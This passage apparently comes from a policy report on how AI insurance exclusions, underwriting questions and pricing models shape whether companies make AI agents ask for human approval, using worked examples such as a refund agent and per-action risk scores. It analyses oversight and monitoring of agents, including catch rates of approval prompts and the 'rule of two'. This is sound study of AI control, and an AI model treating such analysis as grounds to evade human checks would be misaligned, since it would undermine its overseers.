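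About 40% of the filings in the April analysis were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit. If a company has $1 million of ordinary cover and $10 million of excess cover, an AI exclusion in the excess policy makes no difference to the $300,000 refund incident, but it could leave the company without $9 million of protection after a $10 million incident. These exclusions therefore shift the largest losses back to deployers first, and those may be the losses deployers think about least.

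### Insurance that names AI

Affirmative cover expressly insures AI losses. An insurer can add it to an existing policy, such as a cyber policy, often with a lower limit for AI than for other losses. If a $5 million cyber policy had a $250,000 limit for AI errors, the policyholder could recover at most $250,000 for an AI error, even if the full $5 million remained.

Other insurers sell standalone policies. Trout and colleagues describe some that cover invented answers, data leaks, intellectual property infringement and reputational damage, with limits up to $50 million. They say these policies are expensive, in short supply and often narrow, and that the largest companies will need limits ten to 100 times higher. Even a $1 million policy would be ample for the refund incident, but the retailer would have difficulty finding one that covered wrongful payments.

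In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced an insurance policy for its agents that is tied to the AIUC-1 certificate. A vendor's insurance may not cover its customers' own losses. Unless the policy or the contract says otherwise, the customer may first have to show that the vendor owes it money, and vendors' contracts often cap how much the vendor can owe.

Insurers have begun selling to companies that use agents, not just those that make them. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a standalone policy for US businesses whose agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy addresses losses that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). Small companies are a sensible market because they rarely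 have the bargaining power to get an exclusion removed.

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, combines insurance with controls on what agents can do. It plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor started with $10 million in funding, Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports. That would pay for 33 incidents like the retailer's if Harbor spent nothing on staff or software, so it will probably need backing from larger insurers to cover serious losses.

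Few companies seem to have this cover yet. Fenwick says that affirmative products "are not yet widely adopted", and Kenneally told Hinton that most companies haven't bought an AI policy. In August, Rosanes reported that there was no "admitted" product to replace the cover that the exclusions remove. An admitted insurer has a state license, and if it fails, a state fund generally protects its policyholders. By contrast, when insurers began excluding cyber losses, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance.

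#### Losses that an AI policy may still leave out

An AI insurance policy might not cover the most likely cause of an agent's mistake, which is a failure of the underlying model. Most agents depend on a model from one of three developers, so a single fault could cause claims from thousands of companies at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from model failures, including invented answers, until they can handle this risk.

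Under such a clause, the retailer's insurer would pay if the vendor had set up the refund agent wrongly, but not if the model had made up a refund rule. Trout and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to tell the two apart without proper logs. A company with such a policy would have a strong reason to keep detailed records of what its agents do, but not necessarily to have them ask for approval.

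The definition of a single loss can matter just as much. Suppose the retailer's policy covers wrongful refunds with a $1,000 deductible for each loss. If the 1,500 refunds count as one loss, the insurer pays $59,000. If they count as 1,500 separate losses of $40, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies define when repeated errors count as a single loss, for example whether similar mistakes caused by one faulty dataset do.

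### How an exclusion affects caution

An exclusion can remove moral hazard by making the company that controls the agent bear the loss. The insured company in the first section kept 20% of any loss, so it had little reason to pay for approval prompts. If its insurer excluded AI, the company would bear the whole loss. The table uses the same assumptions as before, in which one action in 10,000 causes a $20,000 loss.

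| Check before each action | Expected saving if the company is insured | Expected saving after an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions | $0.05 | $0.27 |
| Person who catches 60% | $0.24 | $1.20 |
| Automated check that catches 89% | $0.36 | $1.78 |

Under the exclusion, prompts that cost 50 cents each are worthwhile only if people catch more than a quarter of harmful actions. Anthropic's testers caught about half that share. An exclusion would therefore give the company a much better reason to adopt an automated check than to bring back prompts for routine actions, though it would also make prompts before the riskiest actions more valuable.

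Being careful doesn't restore the company's cover, however. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that leads to a structural failure. Even if staff had reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the loss arose from generative AI and refuse to pay. CG 40 47 also makes no distinction between an agent in bypass mode and one that asks before every command.

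Jones Day suggests that companies negotiate exceptions for incidental uses of AI and for ordinary negligence. With a negligence exception, an approval prompt might help restore cover, because the company could blame the loss on the employee who carelessly approved the action. The company would then have a reason to keep a person in the process even if that person caught no errors. The analysts cited by Big “I” expect some insurers to make exceptions for AI use that the company has disclosed and that an auditor can check. Under those exceptions, keeping records would help a company get cover more than requiring approvals would.

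An exclusion may also leave outsiders, rather than the deployer, with some of the loss. Suppose a company has $200,000 in assets and liability insurance with a $25,000 deductible, and its agent causes a client to lose $500,000. If the insurance covers the claim, the client is paid in full and the company loses $25,000. With an exclusion, the company could lose all $200,000, which gives it eight times as much reason to be careful, but the client would not recover the other $300,000.

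### Whether companies know what they have lost

A company that doesn't know about an exclusion in its policy will keep the careless habits that insurance encourages. It will expect an automated check to save it only 36 cents, when the check would actually save it $1.78 because the insurer won't pay for the loss. It may therefore decide not to use the check.

People who work in insurance think this is common. Kenneally told Hinton that companies have, "unbeknownst to them, lost protections that they assumed" their general liability or cyber policies gave them, often without notice. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) tells insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked. The broker Gallagher says many project owners and public agencies still assume that a standard general liability policy gives broad protection against injury and damage.

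These are informed judgments rather than measurements, and they come from people who benefit when companies worry about their cover. Kenneally sells evidence to insurers, Gallagher arranges insurance and Fenwick advises policyholders. They may well be right, since few people read long renewal documents closely and some of the changes are hard to spot. But a survey comparing companies' beliefs about their cover with their policy wording would be much stronger evidence.

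One survey seems to point the other way. Trout and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry group, in which over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance tailored to generative AI. Leaders sure their existing policies covered everything would have had less reason to say they needed it. Still, someone can want better insurance without knowing whether their current policy has an exclusion, and the survey came out before the ISO forms took effect.

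Many US states require insurers to tell business customers when a renewal reduces their cover, at least for some types of policy. The notice usually goes to whoever buys the company's insurance, often someone in the finance department. The administrator who decides whether developers can use bypass mode may never see it. An exclusion can make the company's agents more cautious only if someone notices the clause, realizes that it applies to agents and tells the administrator.

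## How insurers assess and price autonomy

An exclusion removes cover no matter how carefully a company runs its agents. An insurer that wants to keep covering them can find out what they do without approval during underwriting, when it assesses a risk before selling a policy. It can then charge more for looser settings or refuse to sell. As in the first section's example, a premium that depended on those settings could give an insured company a reason to have its agents ask for approval again. Insurers have begun asking about AI, but there is little public evidence that they price approval settings, and under the most detailed pricing method proposed so far, agents could skip most approvals.

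### What underwriters should ask

Trout and colleagues list the questions they think underwriters should ask about an agent, including whether it recommends actions or carries them out and how much human oversight it has. They also want companies to explain how people take over from the agent, ideally with figures on how often people override it.

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent answers these questions after adopting its $100 approval threshold.

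| Question | Retailer's answer | What the insurer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent recommend or act? | It pays refunds up to $100 and recommends larger ones | Whether a fraudster could split one large refund into several small ones |
| How much human oversight is there? | Staff approve every refund over $100 | Whether staff read the requests |
| How often do people override the agent? | Staff refuse 2% of large refunds | How many they should have refused |

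The override rate is the most informative of the three answers, but it is hard to interpret. If staff override 2% of large refunds, they may be catching all the wrong ones, but if 10% are wrong, they are catching a fifth at best. An insurer could find out which is the case by asking for the results of a test with planted requests.

Trout and colleagues also suggest checking whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain basic safeguards such as the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and either contacting outsiders or making important changes. The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends them money. An underwriter who knew the rule might worry more about that combination than about the approval threshold.

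Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and that insurers collect the answers only once a year. Permission modes can change more often. A company that had never chosen a mode for Claude Code could have written in August 2026 that its developers approved commands by hand. By October, Anthropic's new default would have made that answer wrong, even though no one at the company had changed a setting.

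They therefore recommend frequent testing and, later, the use of data from model developers and cloud providers. An insurer could use agents' activity records to check how often an agent takes high-impact actions and whether its approval checkpoints appear when they should. This would expose a company that claimed to require approval but let its staff use bypass mode.

### From answers to a premium

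Trout and colleagues propose this pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The table explains each term and gives an illustrative value for the retailer. The severity is the $300,000 cost of the faulty weekend described in the previous section.

| Term | What it measures | How an insurer could estimate it | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
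| Severity | Cost of an incident | Past incidents, plus tests in which experts try to make the agent do its worst | $300,000 |
| Probability | Chance of an incident per action | Tests under normal conditions, until there are enough claims | 1 in 3.65 million |
| Exposure | How much the company uses the agent | Recorded usage, or company size as a rough substitute | 365,000 refunds a year |
| System | The agent's design and safeguards | Answers to the underwriting questions, audits | 1.0 |
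| Sector | How costly mistakes are in this industry | Comparison with other industries | 0.8 |
| Accumulation | Risk that one fault hits many policyholders at once | Models of shared failures | 1.25 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | The insurer's choice | 10% |

The first three terms give an expected loss of $30,000 a year, equivalent to one such weekend every ten years. The sector and accumulation adjustments happen to cancel, so the premium is $30,000 ÷ 0.9, or $33,333. A real premium would also cover the insurer's running costs, which the formula omits.

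Now suppose the insurer gives a 25% discount for a safeguard, which lowers the system term to 0.75. The premium falls to $25,000, saving the retailer $8,333 a year. Whether that changes the retailer's behavior depends on what the safeguard costs:

- Approving only refunds over $100 takes $15 of staff time a day, or $5,475 a year, so the discount more than covers it.
- Approving every refund costs about $500 a day, or $182,500 a year. That is more than five times the original premium, so no discount could pay for it.

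A discount can therefore encourage a few targeted approvals, but it is unlikely to bring back approval of routine actions in a business like this one. A limit on hourly refunds would be even better value because it costs almost nothing to run.

The safeguard could enter the formula in two places. If tests showed that an hourly limit halved the chance of an incident, the probability term would halve and the premium would drop to $16,667. Applying the 25% discount as well would count the same benefit twice. Trout and colleagues intend the system term for features whose effect is hard to measure. Human approval is probably one of them, because a test of the agent usually won't include the retailer's own staff. The insurer might then give the same discount to a company whose staff catch 60% of bad refunds and one whose staff catch 5%.

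Rare incidents are also difficult to price by testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one refund in 3.65 million would cause an incident, a tester would have to run about 11 million refunds without one. Testers can concentrate on the most dangerous situations, but then the insurer has to estimate how often those situations come up. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that probability is harder to estimate than severity. Underwriters would therefore have to rely on judgment to estimate the probability of an incident, which is what approval settings are supposed to affect.

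### What insurers do now

Most of these ideas are recommendations. Some of the report's co-authors work for the insurer QBE or the broker Aon, so the ideas have some support in the industry, although the report says co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

#### Application forms

Few insurers' application forms for AI risks are public, and the available questions are fairly basic. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* cites Philadelphia Indemnity, which has required applicants to estimate the percentage of their revenue that comes from AI software or services. The answer shows how much AI a company sells, but very little about how its own staff use agents.

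The *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application*, a form for software companies, includes yes-or-no questions on whether the applicant builds its own models, depends on other companies' models, collects data from the web, and lets customers modify or deploy agents. None of these concerns human approval. The form also covers whether the company keeps separate backups and tests them, which would have been relevant to PocketOS.

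Some insurers appear to go further. According to Security Frontier's *What Your Cyber Insurer Now Asks About AI*, W.R. Berkley, AIG, Great American, Hiscox and AXA XL have added AI sections to their 2026 renewal forms, with questions about human oversight among other subjects. Security Frontier drew partly on brokers' guidance and insurers' public comments, so this is weaker evidence than the forms themselves would be. As with contracts, "human oversight" on a form doesn't necessarily mean approval prompts.

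#### Prices

Fenwick reports that some insurers have raised premiums or added scrutiny because of AI. But a higher premium for using AI at all gives a company no reason to choose a stricter permission mode. Chubb suggests that risk managers ask what evidence of board oversight and governance would help them in underwriting. Companies would have less need to ask if insurers published what each safeguard was worth.

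Standalone AI liability policies cost from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Their limits range from $2 million to $50 million, so much of the price difference may come from the amount of cover and the size of the customer.

Insurers have good reasons for not having precise prices yet. Carrier Management (2026) reports that they have little history of AI claims, and that several large insurers are still reviewing how their cyber policies apply to agents. Li adds that agents leave thin records and may behave differently when given the same task twice. A staff member at Munich Re, which has a team that tries to measure the risk of AI models, told Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* that adding new underwriting questions "is not sufficient".

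*AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the broker Lockton has warned that transactions made by agents could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. The law firm Browne Jacobson also says in *When AI goes off-script* that agents can change their approach far faster than people can intervene. If insurers come to share this view, they may stop giving much credit for a person who can step in, and look instead for controls that act before or during the agent's work.

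#### Conditions in policies

An insurer could also make human approval a condition of cover. Published policy wordings that do this for agents are hard to find, but insurers may be moving in that direction. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis on professional liability insurance, which found that insurers moved from silence on AI to either explicit warranties or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026. In insurance, a warranty can be a promise by the policyholder that must hold for the cover to apply, so an approval requirement would fit naturally in one.

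Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) advises companies to look for new clauses that mention "autonomous decision-making" and to know whether their staff must review AI outputs before using them. This is advice to buyers, so it doesn't show that insurers require such reviews.

Even without a special clause, a company's answers on its insurance application can work like a condition of coverage. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy on the grounds that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor login, and the two sides then agreed to cancel it. A retailer could face a similar dispute if it told its insurer that staff approve every refund over $100, then raised the threshold to $1,000 without telling the insurer. The retailer's administrator would have a strong reason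 to leave the threshold at $100, but only if whoever completed the application had told the administrator about that answer.

Giving an agent more freedom may also weaken a company's claim, because a bad action looks less like unauthorized access when the agent has broader permissions. Carrier Management reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the decision as a non-cyber event.

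### Pricing an agent's actions

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a much more detailed way to price autonomy, in which the insurer prices each task based on who the customer is, what the task is, and the record of what the agent did. They argue that an insurer shouldn't charge one price for a particular agent, because the same command may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank's live system.

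#### How the method scores a task

A program first classifies every action as reading, writing, deleting, sending a message and so on. It then gives the action a score:

action score = irreversibility × weighted average of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution

Irreversibility runs from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. An external email gets 0.8, and an edit to a file with saved earlier versions gets 0.1. Because the rest of the score is multiplied by irreversibility, an action that changes nothing always scores zero. Reach measures how much the action could affect, and attribution measures how clearly the records would show that the agent caused a loss.

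One worked example involves an agent that repairs some code and then runs a migration, which restructures or converts data, on a live database. The migration gets 0.9 for irreversibility. Under the weights for coding tasks, its score is:

0.9 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

The numbers in brackets are the weights and values for reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution, in that order. Of the agent's other nine actions, eight score zero and the code edit scores 0.08.

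The score for the whole task combines the average score of its actions with the scores of the riskiest ones, so one dangerous step still raises the total among many harmless ones. Here the average is 0.07 and the riskiest action scores 0.62, so the task scores 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.29. A formula converts that score into a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

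The premium adds a 5% margin, a $50 administrative charge and 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, bringing it to $12,324. It covers a single task and equals 42% of the amount at stake. A sensible company would instead have an engineer check the migration first, which costs $80 under the paper's assumptions. The example is more useful for identifying the step that needs attention than for showing what insurance should cost.

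Xu and colleagues calculate an insurance claim from a loss by subtracting the deductible, applying the policy's limit and removing any share the customer agreed to bear. They also reduce the claim if the evidence that the agent caused the loss is weak.

#### When the agent should stop for review

The researchers would have an action reviewed only if the review reduces the expected claim by at least as much as it costs. Their default review costs range from $20 to $220. If a review instead cost $15 and prevented 80% of the expected claim, it would meet this rule only when the expected claim was at least $18.75.

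| Action | Expected claim without review | Claim avoided | Cost of review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a live database | $50.00 | $40 | $15 | Review |
| Edit to a test file | $6.25 | $5 | $15 | Proceed |

This resembles the first section's decision rule, with the insurer's expected claim in place of the decider's share of the loss. It has the same weakness, which is that someone has to estimate how often reviewers catch a problem. Xu and colleagues assume that a review removes a fixed share of the expected claim. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, reviewing the database change would reduce the expected claim by only $6.80, so the agent should proceed without review there too. A $15 review would be worthwhile only if the expected claim exceeded about $110.

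Counting only claims also leaves out losses below the deductible. Under the paper's default terms, a software company with $35,000 of assets at risk has a $1,750 deductible. If an action could cause a loss of at most $1,500, the expected claim is zero, so the rule never triggers a review, even though the company would bear the whole loss. A company that adopted its insurer's rule would need its own rule for these smaller losses.

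Weak records cause a similar problem. If the company couldn't prove from its logs that an agent caused a loss, the expected claim would be smaller, so the rule would require fewer reviews and the premium would be lower. The lower premium would seem like a bargain, but the company would have trouble collecting after a loss.

In the database example, the researchers use a simpler alarm based on the same scores, which goes off when the estimated chance of failure exceeds 15% and the next action is hard to reverse. Only the migration meets both conditions, so the agent would stop once in ten actions. A premium tied to the estimated chance of failure would also change as the agent works. The estimate starts at 4.7% and reaches 22.6% at the migration, so the premium would be almost five times as high at that step as at the start.

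#### What the tests found

Xu and colleagues first tested their prices on simulated customers, in five runs of 5,000 tasks each. A flat price, the same for every customer of a product, differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from the agent's record cut this error to $569. The flat price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and subsidized financial customers by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would eventually leave, raising the price for everyone else.

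The size of the improvement depends heavily on the simulation's design. The program gave each task a hidden chance of failure, then used that number to generate both the agent's actions and the correct price. The record of those actions was therefore bound to contain good information about the price, but real records may contain much less.

The researchers next matched 1,000 real records of coding agents at work to hypothetical customers. They compared several ways of deciding when to intervene, for example by ordering a review or moving the agent into a sandbox.

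| Method | Tasks with an intervention | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Intervene for every dangerous type of action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow an AI panel's recommendations | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Intervene when the avoided claim justifies the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last method cut the worst losses by 72% while intervening in fewer than one in five tasks. The test used real agent actions but no actual insurance claims. The researchers used their own rules to estimate the losses and the share of each loss that an intervention would prevent. They set the scale of the losses with the help of 31 public events, including Air Canada's C$812 chatbot case and the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which had a projected cost of $2.3 billion.

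An expert checked the suggested labels on 300 of the records and accepted 295 unchanged. The expert saw each label before judging it, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a blind review would be. Approval prompts have the same problem. Reviewers fully agreed with the explanation for the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly agreed in the rest. The researchers say the audit doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

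A separate test suggests that the scores predict failure only moderately well. Given one coding task that failed and one that succeeded, the method rated the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores might predict insurance claims better or worse than this, because a failed coding task isn't the same as an insured loss. Still, an insurer that based large premium differences on a signal this weak would overcharge many careful customers.

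Even with better information and the 30% charge for extreme losses, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulations. Raising the charge to 100% increased that figure to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. The simulation left out real insurers' other capital and their ability to buy insurance themselves.

### Insurance that replaces routine approval

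Xu and colleagues want to make autonomy affordable. They argue that companies keep people in the process partly so that someone is accountable for mistakes, and that insurance could take over some of that role. They write that human oversight should be used where it reduces losses, not "retained as a default liability shield".

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent tasks and pays an engineer $80 to review each one, for a total of $80,000. If it reviewed only the 18.8% that the rule selected and let the rest run without review, it would spend $15,040. It could then pay up to $64,960 for insurance, or about $65 per task, without spending more than before, as long as the policy covered the additional losses.

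Insurers' need for customers complicates the argument that they counteract users' dislike of approval prompts. An insurer wants fewer and smaller claims, but a company that uses no agents doesn't need to insure them. Trout and colleagues present insurance as a way to give businesses the confidence to adopt agents. If an insurer's controls halved the expected loss per task and the company responded by running three times as many tasks, total expected losses would rise by half.

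Fewer approvals needn't mean less care, however. Reviewers who see 188 risky tasks may do better than reviewers who see 1,000 mostly harmless ones, for the reasons discussed earlier. An insurer that asked for those 188 reviews, a sandbox and good backups could reduce losses more than an employer that made its staff approve everything. Many users would welcome these measures, even though they avoid approving every task.

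The insurer's main condition might be a limit on the agent's job. Xu and colleagues say their method works only for agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable work. The retailer's refund agent would probably qualify. A general assistant that both edits code and negotiates contracts would not, because the insurer would have too few comparable cases to price it.

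Under one proposal, customers would disclose an agent's level of autonomy, transaction limits and access to live systems. If a company moved a coding agent into medical or legal decisions without the insurer's agreement, the policy could change or lapse. The company could let its agent work without interruption as long as the agent stayed within its role. An employee who gave the agent wider permissions might put the company's cover at risk, so the administrator would have good reason to lock those permissions even if the insurer never mentioned approval prompts.

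### Charging for measured agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) would base premiums on an agent's traits instead of its actions. The paper defines agency by three traits: how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. It proposes measuring these traits from patterns of activity inside the model, using small detectors trained on example situations. The same technique might let a company strengthen or weaken each trait.

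Insurers would then charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive fields unless the company added safety mechanisms. Regulators could require a minimum amount of insurance, so that companies couldn't avoid the higher premiums by going uninsured. Boddy and Joseph haven't tested whether their measurements work or predict losses.

The second trait, independent operation, is the most relevant to approval prompts. A system scores higher on it if it makes reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. If insurers charged more for this trait, companies would have a reason to choose agents that ask more questions. By contrast, an insurer using Xu and colleagues' method would charge nothing extra for an agent that only read files, even if it never asked.

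An agent's character can also be a poor guide to how much harm it could cause. An agent that drafts internal summaries might be very independent and almost harmless. One that checks with its user at every step could still delete a customer database if the user approved the wrong command. Boddy and Joseph partly allow for this by considering the agent's field, but two agents in the same field can have very different permissions.

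Their measure might also miss the choice of permission mode, which matters most here. Permission modes usually work outside the model, so the same model could have the same agency score in Manual mode and in bypass mode. An insurer would have to ask about the mode separately, but could do so without access to the model's internal activity, which developers may be reluctant to give.

Even if the measurements worked, a surcharge would have a limited effect on routine approval. Suppose the insurer raised the retailer's $33,333 premium by 50% because the refund agent was highly independent. The retailer would save $16,667 a year by switching to an agent that asked more often. That would pay for staff to approve about 90 of the 1,000 refunds made each day.

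## Whether insurance makes policyholders more careful

Insurance encourages carelessness, so the safeguards insurers ask for must offset that effect before they can reduce accidents overall. In a few industries they seem to have more than offset it, and accidents became much rarer. Cyber insurance, the existing market that most resembles insurance for AI agents, has a weaker record.

### Insurance as private regulation

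Economists have usually treated insurance as a source of moral hazard, since a company whose policy will pay for a deleted database has less reason to protect it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue that insurers can reverse this effect. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every claim it prevents. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, charge lower premiums and win customers from its rivals.

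In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare premiums to a tax on risk. A regulator has to decide whether everyone must adopt a safeguard, but an insurer can charge more to customers who don't have it and let them choose. A company that could easily add approval prompts would add them to get the lower premium, while one whose agents do thousands of small tasks would pay the higher premium.

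Insurers may also support precautions that no single customer would pay for. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. The owner gains nothing from protecting the neighbors' cars, but an insurer that covers those cars does, and insurers often gave a 20% discount for installing Lojack. Insurers can also put pressure on governments. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces its building code and price policies accordingly.

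Fuel storage tanks provide some of the best evidence that insurance can make policyholders more careful. When a change in the law forced tank owners to switch from government cleanup funds to private insurance, premiums began to reflect how safe each tank was, and accidents fell by more than 20%. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite an estimate that the switch prevented 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved $400 million in cleanup costs.

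However, a government fund is a weak baseline for judging private insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds that collect a fixed charge, because members pay the same however careless they are. The switch to private insurance may have made tank owners only as careful as they would have been with no insurance.

### The case against

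Suppose a company would lose $100,000 a year to accidents if it had no insurance. With insurance it takes less care, and its losses rise to $130,000. Its insurer then requires safeguards that reduce them to $110,000. The insurer has prevented $20,000 of losses, but they are still $10,000 higher than they would be without insurance.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often do better than this. According to Trout, they regard a deductible as the absence of insurance rather than a way for insurers to make customers careful. They also point out that an insurer may not profit for long from making a customer safer, because a competitor can then offer that customer a lower price. If a $6,000 inspection saves $4,000 a year in claims, the insurer profits only if the customer stays for a second year.

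Insurers may not want risks to fall too far. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) argues that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents this year, but that insurers as a group need risk to persist, or nobody would buy insurance. Other scholars dispute this, and it seems a minor worry for AI agents, because companies are adopting them so quickly that insurers won't soon run out of risk to cover.

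Trout thinks the effect of insurance depends on how careful companies would be without it. An insurer can do a lot to make a company more careful if the company couldn't pay for a catastrophe or its managers ignore rare disasters. Companies already have good reasons to prevent small, frequent accidents, so insurance is more likely to make those worse. Trout finds this pattern in studies of pollution insurance, which seems to have reduced oil spills and tank leaks but sometimes increased routine pollution. Most mistakes by office and coding agents are more like routine pollution than an oil spill.

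### Adverse selection and competition

Insurers also face adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half the companies in a market restrict their agents and expect to lose $10,000 a year, while the other half run them in bypass mode and expect to lose $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge about $30,000. The careful companies then go without insurance, and the insurer has to raise its price to $50,000 to cover the companies that remain.

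In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) expects this to happen with agents because companies can do so much to change their own risk. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that offer financial advice and look equally risky from outside, although only one has reliable filters and human oversight.

Adverse selection isn't inevitable, though. Trout cites research in which people who bought more insurance against natural disasters also took more precautions, apparently because people who worry more do both. In a US study of car insurance, safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor their driving for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer once monitored. An insurer that read an AI agent's activity logs might get a similar result, at least from companies willing to share them.

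Competition can make insurers less demanding. In a soft market, insurers have plenty of money to back new policies and compete for customers by cutting prices and loosening their requirements. After heavy losses the market hardens, so cover becomes scarce and insurers can require more. An insurer that required its customers to ban bypass mode during a soft market could lose them to one that didn't. Employers who want to keep their developers happy would then pass the developers' dislike of interruptions on to the insurer's terms.

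Insurers in any market give small customers less attention. Trout reports that they make a disproportionate effort on policies with limits above about $100 million, and that they do more for one large customer than for many small ones with the same total risk. The evidence for the second point includes a study of German businesses, but that study covered flood insurance, which is only distantly comparable. If a technical review of an agent costs $5,000 and reduces claims by 10%, it pays for itself within a year only for customers with more than $50,000 in expected annual claims. The retailer with the refund agent had expected claims of $30,000 a year, so it would get a questionnaire instead of a review.

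### Four favorable cases

Trout and colleagues present several industries in which insurers helped make a dangerous technology safer.

| Field | What insurers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | Helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test and certify products | Its mark became a test of whether insurers would cover a product, and later part of the law |
| Anesthesia | Shared claims files with researchers and cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices | Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s |
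| Cars | Tested and rated how well each model protects people in a crash | The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in 2010–2016 models than in 1995–1999 models |
| Nuclear power | Inspected plants and set premiums partly on the results | Serious incidents, such as partial core melts, became much rarer |

Underwriters Laboratories shows that insurers can create a safety standard and get a whole industry to adopt it. The number of fires this prevented is harder to estimate, because manufacturers were also learning from experience, and once the law required certification, insurers were no longer the only reason to get it.

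The anesthesia figures are the most impressive of the four. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to find out what had gone wrong. No hospital had enough cases to do this alone. Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims to 32%, though this may be partly because patients filed more claims over minor injuries. Better monitors, drugs and training would probably have saved many patients even without the project. Insurers contributed the data and the discounts, but the doctors did the research and had their own reasons to want fewer deaths.

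For cars, Trout and colleagues attribute much of the 27% improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. They also say that insurers' work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* dates the insurers' crash-testing institute to 1959, so insurers can't take much credit for the fall in the first half of the century. Better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also reduced deaths.

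Car insurance may even have made drivers less careful. Trout cites a study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers became insured. Insurers seem to have succeeded with manufacturers, who redesigned their cars to get better ratings. If the same pattern holds for AI agents, insurers would do more good by testing vendors' automated checks and publishing the results than by asking employers whether their staff read approval prompts.

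Nuclear insurers were good at judging risk with very little data. They estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers had been roughly right.

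After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and an insurer owned by the operators rewarded good results with lower premiums. It is not clear how much of the later improvement in safety came from these measures, because government regulators were inspecting the same plants and every operator knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry.

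In all four fields, insurers either worked together or faced little competition. American Nuclear Insurers, which employs its own nuclear engineers, has a monopoly on some of the coverage that US plants must buy. An operator who dislikes its inspections therefore can't switch to a less strict insurer, the way a company insuring its AI agents can.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal data. The law led to lawsuits, and then to policies that paid for them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, describe a meeting of experts that the US Department of Homeland Security held in 2012 on how to expand the market. The department expected insurers to use their claims data to find out which security measures worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted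 them.

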